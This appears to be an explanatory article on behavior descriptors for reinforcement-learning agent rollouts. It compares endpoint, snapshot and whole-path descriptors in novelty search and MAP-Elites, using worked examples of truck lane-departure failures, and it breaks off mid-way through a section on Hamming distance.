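# Summarizing Long Agent Rollouts as Behavior Descriptors

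## Rollouts, failures and the descriptor that tells them apart

A behavior descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarizes what an agent did during one run. The agent may be a driving program, a walking robot or a controller that parks a car. Each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses its next one, and the record of a run is often thousands of steps long. To group similar runs, a computer reduces each record to a descriptor and treats two runs as alike when their descriptors are close.

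Summarizing rollouts as behavior descriptors grew out of evolutionary robotics. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) used the practice to find robot controllers that behave differently from one another. Software testers have since adopted it to find many different ways in which a single finished agent fails. A poor choice of descriptor can hide some of these failures from testers, because the search usually keeps only one example when two failures get the same descriptor.

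### Rollouts and requirements

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, test agents that learned their tasks by reinforcement learning, which is to say by trial and error with a numerical reward. Their unit is the episode. At each step the agent observes its environment, selects an action and receives a reward, and the episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails, or runs out of time. Other papers call the same thing a trajectory or a rollout. Written out, a rollout of T steps is a sequence of states and actions:

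τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T)

These sequences can be large. One agent in *DreamTest* has to keep a simulated humanoid upright for 300 steps, and 47 numbers describe its joints at each step, so the joint states alone come to 14,100 numbers per rollout. The tester controls only the starting scenario. In the same study's parking task, this scenario consists of 24 numbers that specify the goal slot, the car's starting pose and the slots occupied by other cars.

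Whether a rollout fails depends on the requirement it is checked against. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property over the whole sequence of states and counts any violation of it as a failure. The survey expresses these properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time, in which the operator "always" requires a condition to hold at every step. In one of its examples, two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. A single step that violates this rule makes the rollout a failure, whatever happens afterwards. An "eventually" rule requires a condition to hold at least once. If a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, it can wander far from the goal and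 still satisfy the rule by reaching that distance in time.

Lane keeping has a simple "always" rule that no part of the vehicle may leave its lane. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a study of neural networks that steer a car directly, limits the offset, the distance from the center of the vehicle to the center of the lane, to half the difference between the lane's width and the vehicle's. A truck 2.5 meters wide in a 3.3-meter lane can therefore be at most 0.4 meters off center.

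### Six ways to leave a lane

Suppose a tester records the truck's offset in whole decimeters over ten steps and counts 4 or more as a violation. The six rollouts below are invented, and all of them fail.

| Rollout | Offset at steps 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| A, early slip | 0 4 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| B, late slip with recovery | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 4 4 0 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 0 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 0 |
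| D, slow drift | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 |
| E, erratic | 0 3 1 4 0 2 3 1 2 4 |
| F, sudden exit | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 4 4 |

Some differ only in the order of their values. D and E contain the same ten numbers, and A, B and F each consist of eight zeros and two fours.

A tester would want to tell all six apart, because they probably have different causes and need different repairs. In A the truck slips just after the start and then drives perfectly, which suggests a start-up fault, perhaps a position estimate that has not settled when the controller takes over. A start-up fault cannot explain B. Something on the road, such as a gust on a bridge, is more likely, and the controller recovers within two steps. In C the controller fails to bring the truck back for eight steps, so the fault is in recovery, whatever pushed the truck out. In E the controller seems to overcorrect, so an engineer would look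 at how sharply it responds to small errors. F looks like a sudden loss of information, perhaps because the lane marking disappears for a stretch.

D is harder to diagnose from any one step, since the offset never grows by more than a decimeter at a time. *Testing Between the Test Cases* works through a mechanism that produces this kind of failure. If the steering angle is off by a small constant amount Δδ, a vehicle with speed v and wheelbase L turns at a rate of about v·Δδ/L. The heading error grows in proportion to time, the sideways speed grows with it, and after T seconds the offset comes to

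y(T) = v²·Δδ·T² / (2L)

At 20 meters per second and with a wheelbase of 5 meters, a steering error of about 0.14 degrees uses up the truck's 0.4-meter margin in two seconds. The formula gives a curve that bends upward, while D climbs evenly, but a controller that tracks the road also corrects part of its error as it goes. *Testing Between the Test Cases* therefore treats T as the time a steering error persists despite the network's corrections. It fits T at 1.85 seconds from the steering bias at which laps on a simulated highway began to leave the lane. Calibration can repair this kind of drift but would not help with B or F.

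All six examples depend on a recording that continues after the first violation. Xu and colleagues end an episode when a failure occurs. Under that rule, A and C would both shrink to "0 4", and no descriptor could separate them because they differ only after the failure. A fixed length can also end the recording too soon. F is B moved one step later, so its record stops before any return to the lane, and the tester cannot know whether this truck would have recovered too.

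### From a rollout to a few numbers

The descriptor is a function b that takes a rollout and returns a point in a behavior space, the set of all values the descriptor can have. In *E2R*, Huber, Sane and colleagues (2022) generate grasping movements for robot arms. They require the behavior space to have far fewer dimensions than the rollouts themselves, and count two rollouts as similar when b(τ₁) ≈ b(τ₂). The definition lets the designer choose what information b retains from a rollout.

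A descriptor often consists of two numbers. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, use a different pair for each of three tasks. For a landing spacecraft, they record its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. For a two-legged walker, they average its position relative to the goal and its body angle over the whole run, ignoring the order in which the values occurred. For a taxi in a grid of streets, they count the actions it needs to pick up the passenger and then to drop the passenger off.

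*What are my options?* (2025), a paper on finding alternative routes for an agent, uses a longer code. It divides the space into cells and writes one digit each time the agent enters a new one. The digit is 1 if the previous cell lies below the new one, 2 if it lies to the right, and so on, with 0 for places in the code that the route does not use. An agent that moves up twice and then left gets 1 1 2 followed by zeros. With room for ten cells, the code has 5⁹ possible values, close to two million. It does not record how long the agent stays in a cell, so an agent that waits in one for an hour gets the same digits as one that passes straight through.

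The maximum offset cannot distinguish the six truck rollouts, because it is 4 in all of them. It is still a sensible measure of how badly a test went, and driving researchers use it that way. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) scores each lane-keeping test by the largest distance between the vehicle's center and the lane's center, and declares a failure when that distance exceeds a threshold. Corso and colleagues describe a formal measure of severity called robustness, which is large when a rollout stays far from violation and shrinks as it comes closer. Robustness cannot distinguish the six rollouts either. For the lane rule, it is the smallest value of 4 minus the offset during the run, which is 0 in every row of the table.

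### What the search does with the numbers

A search that only has to produce a failure does not need a descriptor. However, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such methods tend to converge on one failure, typically the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. Asking for more failures does not solve this. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) point out in *The Pursuit of Diversity* that a larger number of failures need not include more distinct ones, and Mazouni and colleagues argue that policy testing should not aim to collect inputs that all lead to similar crashes. The search has to favor failures that differ from one another, and the descriptor defines what counts as different.

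Lehman and Stanley built a search out of that pressure alone. They evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze, and their algorithm, novelty search, ignored how close the robot came to the goal. It rewarded only distance from earlier behavior. The novelty of a candidate x is the mean distance from its descriptor to the k nearest descriptors found so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(b(x), b(μ₁)) + … + dist(b(x), b(μₖ))]

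The neighbors μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were novel when they appeared. In the maze experiments, k was 15, the descriptor was the robot's position at the end of the run, and dist was straight-line distance. A candidate entered the archive permanently if its novelty exceeded a threshold, which started at 3.0. The algorithm lowered the threshold by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and raised it by 20% whenever more than four candidates entered within that many evaluations. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a way to the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal found one in 3 of 40.

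Lehman and Stanley regard it as a strength that many different controllers "collapse to the same behavior", since this keeps the number of behaviors small enough to explore. For a tester, the same collapse can hide a new behavior. If the descriptor is the maximum offset, k is 3, and the archive already holds A, B and C, then D, the first drift seen in this truck, is at distance 0 from each of them. Its novelty is therefore 0, the same as for an exact copy of A, and it is not added to the archive.

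Most current work combines novelty with some measure of quality. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure and the dimensions of the descriptor, and divides the behavior space into a grid. The algorithm starts with a batch of random candidates, then repeats one cycle. It picks a candidate from the grid at random, makes a modified copy, runs the copy, and computes its descriptor and performance. The copy enters the cell that matches its descriptor if the cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant, which it then replaces.

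To see the effect that last step can have, suppose that in the truck example each cell covers one decimeter of maximum offset. Performance is the number of steps in violation, so each cell keeps its worst failure.

1. D arrives, finds cell 4 empty, and enters with a score of 2.
2. A arrives, also with 2. The rule in Mouret and Clune's text, and the test in their pseudocode, ask for a strictly higher score, so D stays. (A comment beside the same line reads "less than or equal"; a programmer who went by the comment would replace D with A at this point.)
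3. C arrives with 8 and takes the cell. The algorithm deletes D.
4. B, E and F arrive with 2 each and cannot dislodge C.

The tester gets one failure, the long excursion, and no sign that there were five others. MAP-Elites makes new candidates from those in the grid, so after step 3 it produces variants of C and no longer tries scenarios close to the one that caused the drift.

The usual scores would not reveal this problem. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists three: coverage (the share of cells with an occupant), the sum of performance over all filled cells, and the best single performance. Coverage counts cell 4 once, whether one kind of failure landed there or six, and the other two scores rise when C replaces D. Mouret and Clune note this limit when they write that the members of their archive are diverse by definition, "at least according to the dimensions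 of the feature space."

### Merging and over-splitting

D is an example of merging, where rollouts that differ in a way that matters get the same descriptor. Merging also occurs outside invented examples. Bartlett and colleagues count distinct failures by grouping the recorded paths of failed runs, and for a humanoid robot they use only its vertical movement. This is enough to detect a fall, but a fall to the left and a fall to the right with the same loss of height would count as one failure, even if one leg's controller caused the first and the other leg's controller caused the second.

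Over-splitting is the opposite mistake, where rollouts get different descriptors although their differences do not matter. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, encounters this problem with cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. An engineer would consider two cut-ins with slightly different lateral offsets the same failure, but low-level measurements can make them look distinct. *Dynasto* therefore extracts features with a clearer meaning before grouping failures.

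Avoiding one of these two mistakes makes the other more likely. A descriptor that kept all ten offsets would separate the six truck rollouts, but it would also separate A from a run with a 3 in place of one of the zeros. How finely a descriptor should separate rollouts depends on how the tester will use the failures. Someone about to recalibrate the steering has no use for thirty versions of D, while someone studying how a drift begins might want all thirty.

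Merging different failures during the search seems worse than splitting one failure into several. *Dynasto* keeps every scenario it finds in memory and removes duplicates afterwards, so an over-split collection takes extra computing time and some sorting. If the algorithm merges failures during the search, it deletes some of them, and later sorting can't recover them. A complete log of all runs would preserve the deleted failures, but it would not include the scenarios that the search never tried because their parent scenarios had been deleted.

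### Describing an agent and describing a run

Much of the literature on descriptors deals with policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions, rather than individual rollouts. In novelty search, each candidate is a policy, and the descriptor is meant to characterize it. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) explain that the policy's parameters produce a sequence of states, the sensors turn these into a sequence of observations, and a further function extracts the descriptor. They then combine these steps into one function that maps a policy directly to its descriptor. This works as long as a policy always produces the same rollout, which Huber and colleagues ensure by assuming a deterministic environment and starting every episode from the same state.

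Failure search usually holds the agent fixed and varies the scenario. In ordinary quality-diversity work, the candidates are policy parameters, but Mazouni and colleagues keep the policy fixed and have each candidate encode a starting situation, on which the policy's behavior depends. The agent must be the same throughout, but test sets drawn from training logs mix many versions of it. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking scenarios with the final agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures.

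The difference affects what makes a descriptor good. When a policy's rollouts vary by chance, researchers who want to describe the policy average over several of them. *AutoQD* (2025), a method that constructs descriptors automatically, calls a descriptor stable if different rollouts of one policy land on roughly the same point, and measures this with 32 rollouts from each of 400 policies. Stability is useful there because a few runs are then enough to place a policy. It can be a problem for a tester with a single policy, because a perfectly stable descriptor would put every failure of that policy on one point. Averaging also hides rare failures. If 31 runs never leave the center of the lane and one reaches an offset of 4 decimeters, the mean of the maximum offsets is 0.125 decimeters. The tester can reasonably ask that the descriptors for repeats of one scenario agree when the agent does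 the same thing in each. Mazouni and colleagues avoid the question by fixing the random seed, so that each scenario yields one rollout, and leave chance to future work.

A tester can also describe the scenario instead of the run. DeepHyperion, the test generator in *Two is Better Than One* (2023), sorts roads into cells by features such as the number of turns and the maximum curvature, and uses the car's distance from the edge of its lane only to measure performance. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* shows a map of the same type, with 412 tests in 48 cells, 13 of them failing. An engineer can use such a map to see which roads are dangerous, but not to tell a drift from a sudden exit when both happen on roads with three turns.

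Descriptors of the run itself often come from older work on policies. Mazouni and colleagues describe each run by their walker's average position and body angle, a descriptor they took from a study that compared walking policies. They count being able to reuse such definitions as an advantage of their approach. Reuse does save effort, but averages that distinguish one walker's gait from another's may still be nearly the same for two quite different falls by a single walker.

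## The final state, and the dispute over it in novelty search

The simplest way to describe a rollout is to keep only its last entry. The first novelty search experiments did this with the maze robot's position, so a robot that drove straight into a corner got the same descriptor as one that circled the maze twice before stopping there.

Researchers have disagreed since 2011 about when summarizing a rollout by its final state loses too much information. Nearly all their evidence comes from searches for a single controller that reaches a goal, and some of it does not apply to a tester who wants to collect failures.

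### The case for the endpoint

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, defend using the endpoint mainly because a robot can stop in only a limited number of places. Their search can keep adding connections to the neural networks that steer the robot, so the number of possible controllers is unlimited, but the search only has to work through the possible endpoints.

They also argue that the endpoint suits the task. The robot has to get to a certain location, and it does not matter how it travels. A run counts as a solution if the robot finishes within five units of the goal. (A robot that drives across the goal and carries on into a dead end has therefore failed.)

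The mazes contain dead ends that lead close to the goal and trap a search that rewards closeness. In the medium maze, novelty search and the goal-directed search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations (each a single simulation of one controller), while the goal-directed search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, the goal-directed search nearly always failed, and novelty search needed an average of 35,109 evaluations in its successful runs.

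The argument from size holds only when walls limit where a robot can end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could drive off into empty space, where every slightly different heading led to a new endpoint. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for goal-directed search. Vehicle testers can face the same problem. Trucks that leave the road at the same bend for the same reason may stop at many different spots in the field beyond, and a descriptor that recorded where they stopped would count these as different failures.

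### Longer and coarser descriptors

Lehman and Stanley tested whether the endpoint works because it has so few values by trying longer descriptors in the hard maze. They recorded the robot's position at up to 200 equally spaced moments and joined the coordinates into a descriptor of up to 400 numbers. Performance did not drop significantly, even at 400. They credit this to NEAT, the evolutionary method they used, which starts with small neural networks and enlarges them over the generations. Small networks mostly produce simple movements, so the search tries these first instead of spending its time on the countless erratic paths that generally require a larger network.

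They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and giving all robots that ended in the same square the same descriptor. They started with two by two squares and doubled the number per side until they had 24 grids, then ran the search 40 times with each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations, and only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The four-by-four grid, which can distinguish only 16 behaviors, was the worst, taking 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as the exact endpoint.

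Novelty search did much worse when the descriptor was the robot's final distance from the goal, which the goal-directed search uses as its score. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, still more than the goal-directed search but far fewer than the 39 it solved with the exact endpoint. The distance can take many more than 16 values. However, it merges all the points on a circle around the goal, which can lie in quite different parts of the maze, while a grid square merges only neighboring points.

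Lehman and Stanley use this contrast to limit their own claim. Merging behaviors does harm when it hides stepping stones, the intermediate behaviors a search often has to pass through before it can reach the goal. If the search has already found a dead end 30 units from the goal, a robot that reaches a promising corridor at the same distance earns no novelty, and the search drops it. But they think it is probably better to merge behaviors that differ only in ways unrelated to the objective.

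### Descendant fitness probability

This account does not define exactly what a stepping stone is. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point this out in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* and propose a measure. In their view, the search benefits when many *similar* candidates map to one behavior, where two candidates are similar if their descendants have similar chances of success.

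They call the measure descendant fitness probability. For a candidate x, it is the probability that a descendant K generations later has fitness f. The calculation allows only mutation, because with crossover the result would depend on the rest of the population. It starts from the probability G that x has y as a descendant:

G₀(x, y) = 1 if y = x, and 0 otherwise

G_K(x, y) = Σ_z G_{K−1}(x, z) · Pr(a child of z is y)

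The second line adds up all the ways to arrive at y through some parent z. Adding the probabilities of all descendants with the same fitness gives the final quantity:

P_K(x, f) = Σ G_K(x, y), over all y with fitness f

Two candidates have the same prospects if they have the same P for every K and every f. Any pair of candidates then falls under one of four relations.

| Relation | Descriptors | Prospects | Effect on the search |
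|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | different | different | Explores both, with good reason |
| Overdiscrimination | different | same | Explores the same prospects twice |
| Weak aliasing | same | same | Saves work and loses nothing |
| Strong aliasing | same | different | Saves work but may overlook a good candidate |

Overdiscrimination is another name for over-splitting. Strong aliasing is merging, although Kistemaker and Whiteson consider it harmful only when the prospects differ too much. They illustrate the relations with a grid of 16 cells. Each cell is a candidate, the best candidate is in a corner, and a mutation moves a candidate to an adjacent cell or leaves it in place. The two corners on either side of the best one are mirror images, so their descendants have the same chances. A descriptor that gives these two corners different values overdiscriminates.

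Two predictions follow. Turning overdiscrimination into weak aliasing should reduce search effort. Turning discrimination into strong aliasing can reduce it only if the merged candidates have similar prospects and previously had dissimilar descriptors.

### Folding the grid

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested the first prediction on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The search starts at (0, 0), and the goal is the opposite corner, (99, 99). A mutation changes each coordinate by at most 3. They averaged the results for each setting over 70 runs and capped each run at two million evaluations.

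At first, each candidate consisted of four points on the grid, only one of which had to reach the goal. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of the 70 runs failed, and when it included three, 21 failed. With only the relevant point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. The grid was then folded along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each cell shared its descriptor with its mirror image. Mirror-image cells have the same prospects here, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations.

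The smaller behavior space does not by itself explain the gain. A fold along the other diagonal shrinks the space by the same amount, but only 6 of 70 runs with it found the goal. This fold maps the goal to the same point as the start, so a candidate that crosses the middle of the grid appears to be heading back to cells the search has already reached.

To test the second prediction, they merged neighboring cells into square blocks with sides of up to 20 cells. This never reduced the search effort, because cells in the same block already had similar descriptors and the search had wasted little effort telling them apart. The search took more effort once a block was wider than a single mutation could cross. With mutations of at most 3, the effort jumped between block widths of 2 and 5, and with mutations of at most 12, it jumped between 10 and 20. The search can't distinguish candidates inside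 a large block, so it wanders at random until a series of mutations happens to take it out. This may also be why the maze search still worked with all but the coarsest grids, if a typical mutation was enough to move the robot's endpoint into another square.

Merging distant cells helped when their prospects were similar. In a smaller grid with a wall across one side, mirror-image cells no longer have exactly the same prospects. Kistemaker and Whiteson merged these cells only where the wall makes little difference, which cut the search effort by more than half. Merging the rest as well seemed slightly less effective, but the difference was not statistically significant.

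### One point or eight

Nobody can compute these probabilities for a robot with an evolving neural network, so Kistemaker and Whiteson judged similarity indirectly in their maze experiments. They compared two descriptors, one recording only the robot's position after 400 steps and the other recording its position every 50 steps, for a total of eight points. Each descriptor got 70 runs in each of three mazes, with a limit of 200,000 evaluations per run. Because a robot's fitness depends only on where it ends up, they assumed that robots with similar endpoints have similar prospects. They then measured how strongly the eighth point correlated with the first seven.

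The correlation is high in the hard maze, where robots that end in the same place have mostly taken the same route. Dropping the first seven points therefore merges runs whose descriptors were already similar. The two descriptors did equally well, as the second prediction implies. This may also explain why long descriptors did no harm in the earlier experiments, though slowly growing networks remain a possible explanation.

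The correlation is lower in the medium maze. Robots reach the same endpoint by different routes, and the eight-point descriptor rewards each new route even when it ends somewhere robots have already reached. The endpoint descriptor, which is the same for all these routes, performed better.

In the third maze, the star maze, which has many narrow corridors, using the endpoint made the search substantially less efficient. By the same reasoning, the endpoint should have worked best there too, since the maze's correlation of 0.55 is only slightly higher than the medium maze's. Kistemaker and Whiteson examined the robots' paths and found that many robots had got stuck in the corridors, so many different controllers had almost the same endpoint. They suggest that the whole path may affect what a controller's offspring can achieve. If so, the endpoint makes controllers with different potential look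 alike. They present this as speculation, and the paper omits the path analysis for lack of space.

For a tester, the star maze is probably the most instructive of the three. Robots can fail by getting stuck in a corridor for different reasons. One may turn too late, while another may follow a wall too closely. The endpoint records where each robot got stuck but not the cause.

The theory is also hard to apply, because a designer would need to know the candidates' prospects to choose a descriptor with confidence. Kistemaker and Whiteson concede that finding a good descriptor "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself."

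### Descriptors aligned with the goal

The endpoint is also useful in a maze because a search that keeps finding new endpoints will eventually find the goal. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) calls this property alignment and shows that it affects how well quality-diversity algorithms perform. *Quality Diversity* (2016), an expansion of that work, defines alignment as the degree to which finding novelty also tends to raise fitness. In a well-aligned descriptor, each value corresponds to a narrow range of fitness, and neighboring values have similar best fitness.

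The unaligned descriptor in these experiments divides the run into fifths and records whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible values, and a search could collect all of them without reaching the goal. In the relatively simple maze used in 2015, searches with unaligned descriptors often took longer to find acceptable solutions. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2016) reports that in harder mazes, searches that relied on an unaligned descriptor could not find the best solutions once the problem was deceptive enough.

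*Quality Diversity* notes that most applications nevertheless use unaligned descriptors, because the variety people want seldom improves performance. For example, someone who wants walking creatures with different numbers of legs doesn't expect extra legs to make them walk better.

One remedy is to use two descriptors together. In the MAP-Elites version, the algorithm keeps a grid for each descriptor, takes the same number of parents from both, and offers every new candidate to both. The endpoint grid can then push the search toward the goal while the other grid collects a variety of behaviors. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* reports that searching with several descriptors overcame the problem in deceptive mazes. A tester could similarly use one descriptor to guide the search toward failures and another to sort them.

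### From one solution to a catalog of failures

If the descriptor is the final offset, the six truck rollouts form two groups. A, B and C end at 0, and D, E and F end at 4. A test that checked only the last step would pass A, B and C, although each broke the lane rule. A truck that never left the center of the lane would also have the same descriptor as these three.

Suppose MAP-Elites uses this descriptor, again with the number of steps in violation as performance. C takes cell 0 with eight steps in violation. D, E and F have two each, so whichever arrives first keeps cell 4. The tester keeps two of the six failures, and they include the slow drift, D, only if it arrives before E and F.

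The grouping also depends on when the recording stops. If it had stopped one step earlier, B and C would still have been at 4 and would have joined D and F, while E, at 2, would have passed the test.

Lehman and Stanley had good reason to ignore the robot's route, because the task was to reach a place. A tester who already knows that the truck left its lane wants to find out how, so the descriptor should include the route. Lehman and Stanley's advice to merge differences unrelated to the objective still makes sense, but differences in route are related to the tester's objective.

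Stepping stones matter less to the tester, who can set up any scenario directly. A controller that solves the hard maze has to evolve through a series of intermediate controllers. Failures may also be common enough to find without a long chain of discoveries, as on the road map described earlier, where about 3% of the tests failed.

They still matter, though. If a gust pushes the truck to an offset of 3 and it recovers, a slightly stronger gust might produce B. The milder scenario is then a stepping stone, but novelty search wouldn't reward it because its final offset is 0, the same as in an uneventful run. MAP-Elites would favor it over an uneventful run if performance measured the largest offset.

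Merging different causes under one endpoint matters more in a catalog of failures than in a maze search. When two controllers share an endpoint in the medium maze, treating them as the same saves time, and the researcher loses nothing as long as some robot reaches the goal. In a catalog, every merged failure is a missing entry. Feiden and Garcke (2023) found that the standard quality-diversity score does not predict well whether an algorithm will solve a maze. Solving a maze may well be a poor predictor of that score too, so the endpoint's good record in mazes should not reassure anyone who wants a complete set of failures.

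Kistemaker and Whiteson's four relations are still useful if we replace a candidate's prospects with the cause of a failure. Two drifts with the same steering error should then share a descriptor, and A and B should not. The relations are still hard to apply in practice, because a tester can only use them to check a descriptor after working out the causes of at least some failures.

### Keeping more of the final state

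The last entry of a rollout usually contains more than a position, and a tester might hope to separate A, B and C by keeping all of it. Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues tried this with simulated robots in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022). In their mazes, the state consists of 36 numbers: the robot's position, its velocity and 32 readings of the distance to the nearest wall. They normally describe a run by its final position and velocity, which are four numbers. Dividing each into 50 intervals gives a grid of 50⁴ cells, or 6.25 million. A grid for the entire state would have been far too large, so they tested the entire state with two versions of novelty search, which need no grid.

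Using the entire final state as the descriptor lowered coverage in both. In the mazes, coverage is the share of final positions that the search reached. The loss was clearest in a maze with several routes to the goal, where one of the searches seemed to level off at a lower coverage, so more time would probably not have made up the difference. Le Tolguenec and colleagues explain that a robot can earn novelty from the extra numbers without reaching a new place. The comparison somewhat favors the short descriptor because coverage counts only positions, but it still shows that extra numbers can lead a search away from the differences its user cares about.

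A short descriptor can miss some kinds of behavior. In a task where a robot stacks boxes, Le Tolguenec and colleagues describe each run by the gripper's final position, which they note cannot capture behavior such as throwing the boxes.

Their own method uses no descriptor. A neural network learns to predict the robot's next state, and a run scores highly if it contains many transitions that the network predicts badly. A transition n steps before the end of the run has the weight γⁿ, so only the end counts when γ is close to 0, much as with a final-state descriptor, and every step counts equally when γ is 1. They used values from 0.99 to 0.999, and the search still reached almost all possible final positions in the mazes, so scoring the whole path need not reduce the variety of endpoints. The weighting would still be risky for a tester with long rollouts, because at 0.99 a transition 100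 steps before the end has about 37% of the weight of the last one, and a transition 1,000 steps before it has practically none.

Adding one number to the truck's final offset, its sideways speed at the last step, changes the groups. This speed is the change in offset since the previous step. It is −4 for B and C, which have just swung back into the lane, 2 for E, which is on its way out, and 0 for A, D and F. Together, the two numbers give the groups {A}, {B, C}, {D, F} and {E}. The slow drift still has the same descriptor as the sudden exit, and the long excursion has the same one as the brief late slip. A and B would also no longer be separated if the recording ran one step longer and the truck stayed on course.

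### Snapshots at other moments

A descriptor can also record the state at a moment before the last. In *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories*, Morel, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) use four such snapshots to search for ways a robot arm can pick up an object.

| What the descriptor records | Moment | Rollouts it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the object | end of the run | all |
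| Orientation of the gripper | halfway through the run | those in which the gripper touched the object |
| Position of the gripper | first touch | successful grasps |
| Orientation of the gripper | first touch | successful grasps |

Two of these moments are fixed times, but first touch is an event. Mazouni and colleagues also use an event, describing their landing spacecraft at its first contact with the ground.

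The conditions in the last column are needed because most random arm movements never touch the object. These movements have no first touch to describe, and variety among them would be of no use. The algorithm of Morel and colleagues fills the next generation one candidate at a time. It picks a descriptor at random from those that apply to at least one remaining candidate, selects the candidate that is most novel by that descriptor, and repeats. At first, candidates are novel mainly because they push the object to new places. The grasp descriptors begin to apply once the first successful grasps appear.

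Morel and colleagues compared this use of separate descriptors with ordinary novelty search on one list of 14 numbers, which joins all four snapshots and has zeros wherever a snapshot does not apply. They ran each method 20 times on a simulated robot with a mug. The separate descriptors produced a larger share of successful grasps and covered a wider range of gripper orientations. After 400 generations, about a quarter of the movements tried were successful grasps. MAP-Elites with the joined list was mostly unsuccessful. The comparison changes both the treatment of missing values and the method of selection, so it can't show which change caused the difference in results.

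Zeros would cause trouble in a search for truck failures. The sideways speed at the first violation is 4 for A, B, C and F, 3 for E, and 1 for D, so it distinguishes D, the slow drift, from the other runs. (The offset at that moment would not help, because an offset of 4 defines the violation.) A truck that never leaves its lane has no first violation, and if the tester entered a zero for its speed, this faultless run would be next to the slow drift in behavior space.

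When a simulator ends each run at the first violation, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, the final state and this snapshot are the same thing. All six trucks then finish at an offset of 4, and the final sideways speed gives {A, B, C, F}, {D} and {E}. If the recording continues, the tester can combine several snapshots:

| Rollout | Offset at step 5 | Sideways speed at first violation | Final offset |
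|---|---|---|---|
| A, early slip | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B, late slip with recovery | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D, slow drift | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| E, erratic | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| F, sudden exit | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These three numbers separate every pair except A and B. The reading at step 5 isolates C, but partly by luck. If the truck had left its lane at step 6 instead of step 2, the reading would have been 0, and C would have had the same descriptor as A and B. In a rollout of thousands of steps, one reading at a fixed time would miss most excursions. A and B share a descriptor because they contain the same slip at different times, and a snapshot of the first violation does not record when it happened.

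## Comparing whole paths step by step

Snapshots at a few moments miss whatever happens between them. A tester can avoid these gaps by using the whole sequence of states or actions as the descriptor. The grouping of rollouts then depends on the distance function, since the same two slips can be far apart under one and identical under another.

### Sampled paths and lockstep distance

The most direct way to describe a path is to record the state at fixed intervals. With an interval of d steps, the descriptor is

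b(τ) = (s_d, s_2d, s_3d, …)

Lehman and Stanley used descriptors of this kind with up to 400 numbers, and Kistemaker and Whiteson compared an eight-point one with the endpoint.

If the tester samples the truck's offset at steps 5 and 10, A and B both get (0, 0), and E and F both get (0, 4). Sampling every second step gives five numbers and separates all six rollouts. An excursion of L steps always contains a sampled step if the sampling interval is no longer than L. So to catch every excursion of 20 steps or more in a 3,000-step rollout, the tester needs 150 samples of each variable.

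Lockstep distance compares the first entry of one path with the first entry of the other, the second with the second, and so on:

d(x, y) = Σ_t |x_t − y_t|

It gives these values for the full ten-step records. The last column compares each rollout with a truck that stays in the center of its lane.

| | B | C | D | E | F | Faultless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early slip | 16 | 24 | 26 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
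| B, late slip with recovery | | 24 | 14 | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | | | 20 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| D, slow drift | | | | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| E, erratic | | | | | 16 | 20 |
| F, sudden exit | | | | | | 8 |

Lockstep distance separates every pair of rollouts, but some of the neighbors are odd. B is the same two-step slip as A at a later time, yet it is 16 from A and only 8 from F, the truck that never came back. A is even closer to the faultless run than to B. This happens because lockstep distance depends on whether two excursions overlap in time. Delaying A by one step puts it 8 from the original, and delaying it by two steps puts it 16 away. Longer delays leave the distance at 16.

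Novelty search with this distance would keep rewarding the same slip at different times. If the archive already contained B, the search would score F as less novel than a run that made A's slip in the middle.

### Hamming distance

Hamming distance applies the same comparison to symbols. The tester first reduces each sensor and motor reading to a few levels, often just low and high, then counts the readings that differ:

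H(x, y) = Σ_t Σ_i [x_t,i ≠ y_t,i]

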